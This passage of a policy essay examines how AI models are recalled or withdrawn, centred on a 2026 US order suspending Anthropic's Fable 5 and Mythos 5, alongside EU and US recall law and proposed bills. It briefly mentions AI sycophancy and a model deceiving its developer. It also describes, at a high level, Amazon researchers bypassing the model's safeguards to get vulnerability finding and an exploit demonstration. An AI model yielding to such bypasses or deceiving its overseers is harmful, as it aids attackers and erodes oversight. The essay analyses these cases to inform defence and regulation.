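Evidence on whether users move elsewhere comes from a related field, sexual deepfakes. MrDeepfakes, a leading website for them, closed in May 2025 after losing a critical service provider, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against such images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three other sites. It estimated how many deepfake posts to expect without these events, based on posts about other kinds of pornography on the same sites. Deepfake activity rose above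 the estimate on all three sites and stayed there.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved to other sites rather than declining. The increases on those sites are good evidence that closing one site doesn't stop its users, but weaker evidence that total activity held steady, because the study doesn't subtract the activity that ended on MrDeepfakes. On one site, the increase also began before either event. Browsing another website is easier than installing an AI model, so mirrors of a withdrawn model might attract fewer of its former users.

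### What partial remedies can do

A notice to hosts is the easiest remedy, and it works best when it lists the hashes of the faulty files. A repository can then find exact copies even if users have renamed them, as they did with the Civitai models. But compressing or fine-tuning a model changes the hash, so a developer that lists only its own files will miss most modified versions.

Developers can also publish a corrected version. Companies that sell access to the model can install it for all their customers at once. Everyone else who runs the model has to choose to install it, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that they will. A person who uses the model because of the fault has no reason to update.

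In November 2022, three months after the first version of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI released version 2.0, which it had trained on data filtered to remove adult images. People who wanted explicit images kept using the old models. Kamachee and colleagues found that three searches for explicit images on Civitai returned 128 results for the second generation and more than 179,000 for the first. The company appears to have stopped filtering out such images for its next generation, SDXL, for which the searches returned at least 300,000 results.

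The comparison is also evidence that safeguards built in before release can work, although the raw counts exaggerate the effect because people made few models of any kind from the second generation. The second generation had 20 explicit fine-tuned models for every 100 ordinary ones, compared with 49 for the first. That ratio fell by about 60%, while the number of search results fell by more than 99%. The filter may have caused some of the second generation's unpopularity, and other changes to the model may have contributed.

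Filtering training data helps with language models too, because people must teach a model what it never learned before they can misuse it. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful examples from training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added later. The filtering method in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

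Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of technical knowledge than for general tendencies such as toxicity, and its success depends on the details. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering also can't stop a user from giving the model dangerous information in a prompt or through a search tool. Its main limitation is that the developer has to anticipate the danger before training, so it doesn't help with a fault nobody noticed until after release.

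Tracing descendants makes the other remedies more useful. Developers who fine-tune a model can name its parent on the new model's page, but some don't, and deleting the parent's page can break the record. Researchers are developing ways to infer a model's ancestry from its weights, or to mark the weights so that copies remain recognizable. People can defeat both methods with some effort, according to Tse and colleagues. Tracing is most useful for warning developers who have no reason to hide where their model came from. Even they may respond slowly, since most of the software projects in Kim's study switched models only after the old one was shut down.

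A staged release gives the developer a period in which recall still works. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 in 2026 because of the risk of misuse. It first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If a serious fault had appeared during the API stage, Z.ai could have switched the model off. A staged release can catch faults that appear in ordinary use within weeks, but it may miss faults that appear only after fine-tuning, because people can't fine-tune the weights freely until they have them.

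### Judging a model against what is already available

Some people argue that an open-weight model should be restricted only for its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond existing models and other technology. The same reasoning applies to withdrawal. If an equally capable and equally unguarded model is easy to download, taking one down prevents little harm and inconveniences its legitimate users. This argument is much stronger for an old model with many substitutes than for the first open model with a dangerous new ability.

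Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions to risk can also accumulate. If five releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, the total rises by 28%, even though every developer can describe its own contribution as minor. Each release then becomes part of what is "already available" when people judge the next one.

To judge how much a new open-weight model adds to misuse, it is fairer to compare it with models people can already run without supervision than with closed models, whose owners can refuse requests, ban users and withdraw the model. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a developer that made the comparison with closed models could argue that its new open model added little to what users could already do. Convenience also affects misuse. Kamachee and colleagues found that a few video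 models accounted for most of the explicit material, even though many others were available, so removing a popular one could reduce misuse until people adapt another.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that closing access to open models by itself moves the danger to places that are harder to see and govern. It compares weights to encryption software, which spreads easily, and proposes controls on computer hardware instead. The argument applies better to a broad ban than to the withdrawal of one faulty model, whose legitimate users can move openly to a corrected version or a competitor. Hardware controls would do little about models small enough to run on a laptop, which are the hardest to recall. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the models and copies without safeguards had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that ordinary computers can run.

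## Withdrawals ordered by governments

To withdraw a hosted model, a government needs to reach only the developer and perhaps a few cloud companies, not everyone who holds a copy. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. Much of the technical account of the case comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the order was a mistake.

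### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and repairing flaws before attackers can exploit them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and officials had not objected.

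Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the problem with White House officials on June 11, during a call about another subject, and that they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

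At least five other companies called senior officials, Axios reported. It was unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Amazon said only that governments often seek its security advice and that it does not discuss the details.

On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to a company source, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. In a letter that arrived shortly after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign national could use either model and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check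 users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening and kept its older models running.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by June 16. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

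### What the government feared

In the June 12 letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. That risk would justify a suspension only if the bypass gave those services something they could not easily get elsewhere.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. An official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called export controls "a last resort"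 after hours of pleading.

The bypass does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get past and went only to selected organizations. An earlier dispute may explain it better. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that would get access to its previous Mythos model, and the company then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarize. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

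Some critics suspected that the June order was revenge against Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government planned no similar controls on rival models, but an official told Axios this was because no other model reached the level Mythos had set. The public evidence is consistent with a real security fear, hostility to the company, or both.

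Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). He reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. None of these conditions is a test that a model can pass or fail. They also go well beyond the original fault because, unlike a carmaker's duty to repair the cars it recalls, they cover models that had not yet been released.

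### Whether the bypass was dangerous

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). All eight models Anthropic tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work, which its safeguards block as a precaution.

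Others partly support this account. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. *The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, cites New York Times reporting that some officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

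The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. Fable 5's underlying model is dangerous because it can do difficult tasks that weaker models cannot, and Anthropic gives no results from trying the technique on those tasks. Anthropic was right to call the technique minor if it worked only on simple tasks, but if it also worked on difficult ones, the government was right to worry even though Amazon's own examples were harmless.

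The government has not explained its reasons for the order in comparable detail. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick asking for the technical evaluations behind the order and whether other available models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary export license applications, had not formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said this wasn't required.

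An overnight pause while experts repeated Amazon's tests would have done users little harm, even if the alarm was false. The longer suspension is harder to defend on the public evidence. Anthropic had already compared Fable 5 with other models by the evening of June 12, and CAISI could have checked that comparison and tried harder tasks while the model was down. But officials may have known of threats they could not disclose, and they had less reason to trust a company that had just refused their request.

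### The critics

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Their main concern was defense, since defenders need the same skill to find and repair flaws that attackers use to find them. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals would ignore export rules anyway. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." If he is right, withdrawing one model does little for safety unless it can do something the others can't.

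People who favor export controls on AI also criticized the order for sorting users by nationality. In Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation pointed out that the order barred even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from research. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a hospital's security team in France. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called it "baffling" that the same government was loosening controls on advanced chips for China, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

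Many critics did not object to governments having the power to withdraw a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived, provided that outside assessments guided it and safeguards prevented political favoritism. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose writer had supported every serious attempt at reviewable AI oversight, argues that the shutdown did not improve safety. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI defended government authority more firmly, saying that companies should not regulate themselves, just as players should not referee their own match. Free-market critics were more skeptical of government intervention. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and that this is not a national security crisis.

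### The repair and its price

Anthropic ended the dispute by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to the older model Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

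Anthropic has not disclosed the number of false alarms, but even a small error rate can produce many when misuse is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users make a million coding requests a day and 100 of them use the bypass. A classifier that catches 99% of these would block 99 requests. If it also wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the rest, it stops about 5,000 harmless requests, or roughly 50 for each bypass request it blocks. That could be worthwhile if the 99 requests would have helped someone attack a power grid, but not if, as Anthropic maintains, an attacker could get the same answers from another model.

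Officials first asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A company with a classifier ready might have satisfied them that afternoon without a withdrawal, but training one took longer than 90 minutes, so in practice Anthropic could only withdraw the model. Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating such bypasses.

### Customers and investors

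The suspension disrupted few businesses because the models were new. Most large companies had not yet built Fable 5 into their products, and it was expensive for consumers, according to Forrester's *Total Recall*. The main exceptions may have been companies whose software switches automatically to the newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to check for this automatic switching, since it could leave them dependent on a suspended model they had not chosen.

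One customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 and asked a judge to strike down the order. The company claimed that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. It might have been counting on the model for a new product, but it can't have lost a long-established one, because the model had been available for only three days. Legion dropped the suit when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, and no court ruled on whether the order was legal.

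The order also affected how investors might value Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days ahead at about $627 billion during the ban and $720 billion after it, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These figures come from one forecaster, but they suggest that the ban mainly worsened the pessimistic case. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that similar orders could recur and do "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In the economic models of recall, a company can protect its reputation by acting early or staying quiet, but a government order takes that choice away.

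### Allied governments

European politicians who disagree on most other issues saw the suspension as proof that their countries depend too heavily on American technology. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation this dependent "can be unplugged overnight." A European Commission spokesperson said the suspension showed the need for technological sovereignty.

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, disputes the claim that the US government aimed a "kill switch" at Europe. Officials had first asked Anthropic to pull the models for everyone, including Americans. He argues that they turned to a rule about foreigners because export control was the strongest legal tool they could use immediately, and it gave them no obvious way to stop Americans from using a model at home.

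His argument fits the first two weeks, when the suspension treated everyone alike, better than what followed. From June 26 the government let approved American organizations use Mythos 5 again, while defenders in allied countries waited. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners.

### Rival developers

On June 26, while the order was in force, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request and postponed the full launch. Sam Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

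The order probably made that request harder to refuse. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, say the restrictions on Anthropic reverberated particularly at OpenAI. But OpenAI might have agreed to a staged launch anyway under the executive order Trump signed on June 2, which invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

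Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. Regulators of ordinary goods also prefer persuasion to orders, and persuasion becomes easier once a regulator has carried out a threat. Counting only formal orders would understate the government's influence because it would leave out OpenAI's delay.

### An export that never leaves the server

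The Commerce Department treated access to the models as an export, for the first time, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Export law usually concerns things that cross a border or pass into foreign hands, and a hosted model's weights do neither when someone uses it. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license and takes effect without public consultation.

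The department relied on its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that might serve foreign military intelligence. But in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the same bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the law to such access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

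The government's best reply may be that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would be enough. Similarly, people can, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet sharing that version with a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the legal framework plausible on its face but thought it far from clear that remote use was an export.

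### Orders in other countries

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, did not inform the people whose data it collected, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day.

Less than two weeks later, the Garante published a list of requirements and gave OpenAI until April 30 to meet most of them. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, after publishing more information about its use of personal data, letting Europeans object to the use of their data in training, and asking Italian users to confirm their age.

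| Case | Legal basis | Speed | Scope | Remedy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Data protection law | About a day after the order | Users in Italy | Privacy notices, a right to object, age checks | After four weeks |
| DeepSeek's app, South Korea, 2025 | Data protection law; the company agreed to the regulator's request | Downloads stopped on February 15 | New downloads only | Changes to privacy practices | After ten weeks |
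| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Rules on prohibited online content | Block announced on January 10 | Users in Indonesia | Promised measures against misuse | After three weeks, on conditions |
| Fable 5, United States, 2026 | Export control | Hours after the letter | Foreign nationals in the order, everyone in practice | New classifier and promises to the government | After 19 days |

OpenAI could obey the Italian order without affecting other countries because a service can estimate a user's location from their internet address. Anthropic could not identify nationality this way, since a Canadian in Chicago looks like any other user there. The American order therefore affected many more people than its wording required. An order that a company can carry out precisely will do less unnecessary damage, even if it is imperfect. A national block, for example, mainly stops users who don't care enough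 to disguise their location with common software.

The Garante also told OpenAI publicly what it had to change, and outsiders could easily check some of the changes, such as whether ChatGPT asked users in Italy for their age. Anthropic had no public list of conditions during its suspension, and outsiders still can't tell which of its concessions persuaded Lutnick. Some of this difference comes from the faults rather than the regulators, because missing privacy notices are much easier to specify than an acceptable level of resistance to misuse.

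It is unclear how much the Italian ban harmed users. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Their *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used a larger sample and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Both studies cover only a few days or weeks soon after ChatGPT's release, when few programmers depended on it.

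A government has less power over a company based abroad. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the weights of DeepSeek's main models and run them. Indonesia needed less cooperation from xAI because it could block Grok within its own borders. Only a government with authority over the developer can easily withdraw a hosted model worldwide, and for most leading models that is the US government.

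These cases show that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn within hours or days if the developer obeys or the government controls the network. There are too few cases, and the models' faults differ too much, to show how often such orders are justified. Quick compliance is also no evidence that an order was right, since Anthropic shut down Fable 5 the same evening while insisting that it was safe. That shutdown came about a day after Jassy's call, whereas Tesla's recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation. NHTSA had time to collect evidence and hear Tesla's objections, but the cars stayed on the road throughout.

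## What legal powers exist and how an AI recall power could work

The US government had to use an export rule to stop Fable 5 because Congress has passed recall laws for cars, consumer products, medical devices and food, but never for AI models. The European Union's AI Act includes recall powers, and members of Congress are now considering a US recall power over AI models.

### American recall powers over other goods

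| Product | Agency | What the agency must show | Steps around the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | NHTSA | A safety defect or a breach of a safety standard | The maker first presents its case. If it defies the order, the government must prove the defect in court |
| Consumer products | Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | A "substantial product hazard" | A formal hearing comes first |
| Medical devices | FDA | A reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death | The FDA can halt sales and use at once, then offers a hearing before it orders a recall |
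| Food | FDA | A reasonable probability that contaminated or mislabeled food will cause serious harm or death | The company first gets a chance to recall, then a hearing within two days of an order to stop sales |

For most drugs, the FDA has no power to order a recall and relies on requests and public warnings.

Agencies seldom issue these orders. Congress gave the FDA general power to order food recalls in January 2011, and the agency first used it in April 2018, after Triangle Pharmanaturals refused to recall herbal products in which the FDA had found salmonella. In 2013 the agency had sent two companies the formal letter that precedes an order, and both then recalled their products.

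A contested order can take years. The CPSC filed a complaint against Amazon in July 2021 over carbon monoxide detectors, hair dryers and children's sleepwear sold through its site, and issued its final order in January 2025. In April 2023 NHTSA asked the manufacturer ARC Automotive to recall about 67 million air bag inflators. ARC refused, and by the summer of 2024 NHTSA had issued only an initial decision.

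Most recalls are called voluntary because both sides would rather settle. The agency avoids a long case that it might lose, and the company keeps some control over the timing and wording. The term is misleading for cars, since a carmaker that concludes its car has a safety defect must recall it by law. For these recalls, "voluntary" means only that NHTSA did not have to order the recall.

There is little evidence on whether companies act sooner once an agency gains the power to order recalls. The two letters of 2013 suggest that the threat can work in some cases. But the health department's inspector general examined 30 food recalls from 2012 to 2015, after the FDA gained the power, and found that companies began them an average of 57 days (median 29) after the agency learned of the hazard. The auditors did not choose the recalls at random or compare them with recalls before 2011, so companies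 may have been even slower without the power. The audit does show that a power the agency hardly ever uses doesn't guarantee fast recalls.

### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines recalling an AI system as getting it back to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use after deployers have received it. (A provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organization that uses one.) Switching off a hosted system is therefore a recall in EU law. The European Commission's original proposal covered only a system's return to its provider, which would have made little sense for software on a server. Withdrawal means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market.

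Three articles matter most:

- **Article 20** covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. A provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.
- **Article 79** lets national authorities evaluate a system that they suspect of presenting such a risk. If it breaches the Act, they can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, they can restrict or recall the system in their own country, and other governments and the Commission then have three months to object.
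- **Article 93** lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern". Read literally, the clause on withdrawal and recall lacks that condition and requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably expect stronger evidence for the more drastic step, but the text doesn't require it. Before the Commission asks for any measures, its AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make the company's promises there binding.

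The EU changed the timetable in 2026 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, but the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models still began on August 2, 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025). *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments mostly gave the EU more time.

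Article 93 therefore applies now, while the duty in Article 20 does not yet bind most high-risk systems. Article 79 also applies, but until the high-risk rules begin, authorities can use it mainly against practices that the Act bans outright and breaches of its transparency rules. General-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No recall under any of these articles appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Commission had held its power for only four months by then, so the absence of public recalls is weak evidence of whether it will use that power.

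### Proposals in Washington

Two days before the order against Fable 5, Anthropic asked in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a federal power to stop or discourage releases that could well lead to catastrophe, but warned against making that power too broad.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1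 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without real human oversight, or escaping control.

Anthropic circulated a rival draft among lawmakers, and Politico published it on October 16. The draft uses similar thresholds for harm, but the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. No other agency could suspend one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected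 that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court |
| When a court reviews the evidence | After a final order, up to 45 days after the first one | Before any order |
| How the court reviews it | Overturns only arbitrary or unlawful orders | Decides every question afresh |
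| Evaluators | Need a federal license | Register with the department and certify themselves |
| State laws | Overrides new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting | Overrides similar laws, and also stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

Dario Amodei moved closer to the FRONTIER Act on November 30, when he outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One would let government block releases, training and internal use that present "an unacceptable risk to the public", through a "well-defined administrative process" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's October draft would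 have overridden several state laws, though the company had promised to rewrite that part. An "unacceptable" risk could be much smaller or more distant than an imminent catastrophe, but the outline leaves lawmakers to define the term.

These proposals focus on what government may do. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists developers' duties to publish safety frameworks, submit to audits and report incidents, but no direct equivalent of a carmaker's duty to recall a defective car, although most recalls of ordinary goods begin with the maker's own decision.

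### The trigger

None of the ten reversals that developers chose to make would clearly have met the thresholds in the American bills, which cover deaths and damage from a single incident. OpenAI's sycophantic update and Grok's sexualized images harmed or endangered people one at a time. A model that contributed to 200 separate deaths would not meet these thresholds, even though one that contributed to 51 deaths in one attack would.

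A high threshold makes sense for an order that shuts down a whole model against its developer's will, but not for anything else. Car law sets a lower threshold, an unreasonable risk to safety, for the manufacturer's own duty to act. An AI law could similarly require developers to correct and report serious faults well before they threatened a catastrophe.

For failures of safeguards, Anthropic has proposed a scale with four criteria:

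- capability gain, or how far the bypass takes a user beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models;
- breadth, or how many different harmful tasks it makes possible;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily someone can find out how to do it.

Anthropic's June proposal left open how to combine the scores, and that choice matters. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3. One bypass is well known, easy and broad, but gives users nothing they couldn't get from a free tool. Another is obscure and narrow, but enables an attack that no other tool can help with.

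| Bypass | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous but useless to attackers | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Obscure but dangerous | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

Adding the scores ranks the useless bypass as more serious, while multiplying them gives the right order. A simpler rule would ignore any bypass that gives no capability gain and use the other three criteria to decide how urgently to act on the rest.

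By Anthropic's account, the technique in Amazon's report would have scored low on capability gain and breadth, so the scale would not have supported a shutdown. But the government and the company would have disputed those two scores. They could have used the scale to decide what to test, such as whether the technique also worked on difficult tasks, but someone independent would still have had to run the tests.

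The FRONTIER Act is also unclear about whether a model should be compared with other public AI models. It counts a model's help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", which might exclude anything a rival's public model can do. Elsewhere, the bill excludes publicly accessible information only when it comes from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The developer and the department could each cite the passage that favors its side. Congress should decide whether the comparison includes other AI models, because if every new model becomes part of the baseline, a series of small increases in risk will never trigger an order.

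Anthropic's scale rates only ways around a safeguard, so it is too narrow for a general recall power. It can't rate a model that flatters people in distress or deceives its own developer. Its example for the most severe class is a bypass that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It makes sense to drop all other work at that point, but a first recall order would need to come earlier.

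### Proof, speed and appeal

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the fault beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. To replace it with a final order, the Secretary would need a written finding with facts and reasons. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding.

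The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department would have 30 days from the request to hold one and decide. At the hearing, the department would have to disclose the information it had relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer, and until a final order was issued, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

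Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. Under this timetable, the suspension could have ended before the department had to rule on an appeal, and without any court examining the evidence. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, there would be no ordinary court review. The Secretary could not repeat the order unless the facts were materially different, but 45 days is long enough to ruin a model's launch.

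Anthropic's draft has the opposite weakness, because the model would stay in use while the department prepared a detailed case. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but they would have to form their own view of evidence that might be hard to understand quickly.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model is worth 1 unit a day to its users and would do 20 units of harm a day if a suspected fault were real. Suspending it is worthwhile as long as the chance of a real fault is above 5%. After a credible report, that chance might be 15%, which justifies a pause. If two days of testing then fail to reproduce the danger and the chance falls to 2%, the model should return. The government can therefore suspend a model on weak evidence at first, provided it must keep looking for better evidence and act on what it finds.

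A reasonable compromise would let the department suspend a model immediately for perhaps three days while independent testers tried to reproduce the fault. Any longer suspension would need a judge's approval, based on the test results. The judge could defer to the department on technical questions but should be able to ask whether a narrower order would be enough. This rule would have let the government pause Fable 5 on the evening of June 12 and required it to defend the pause the following week.

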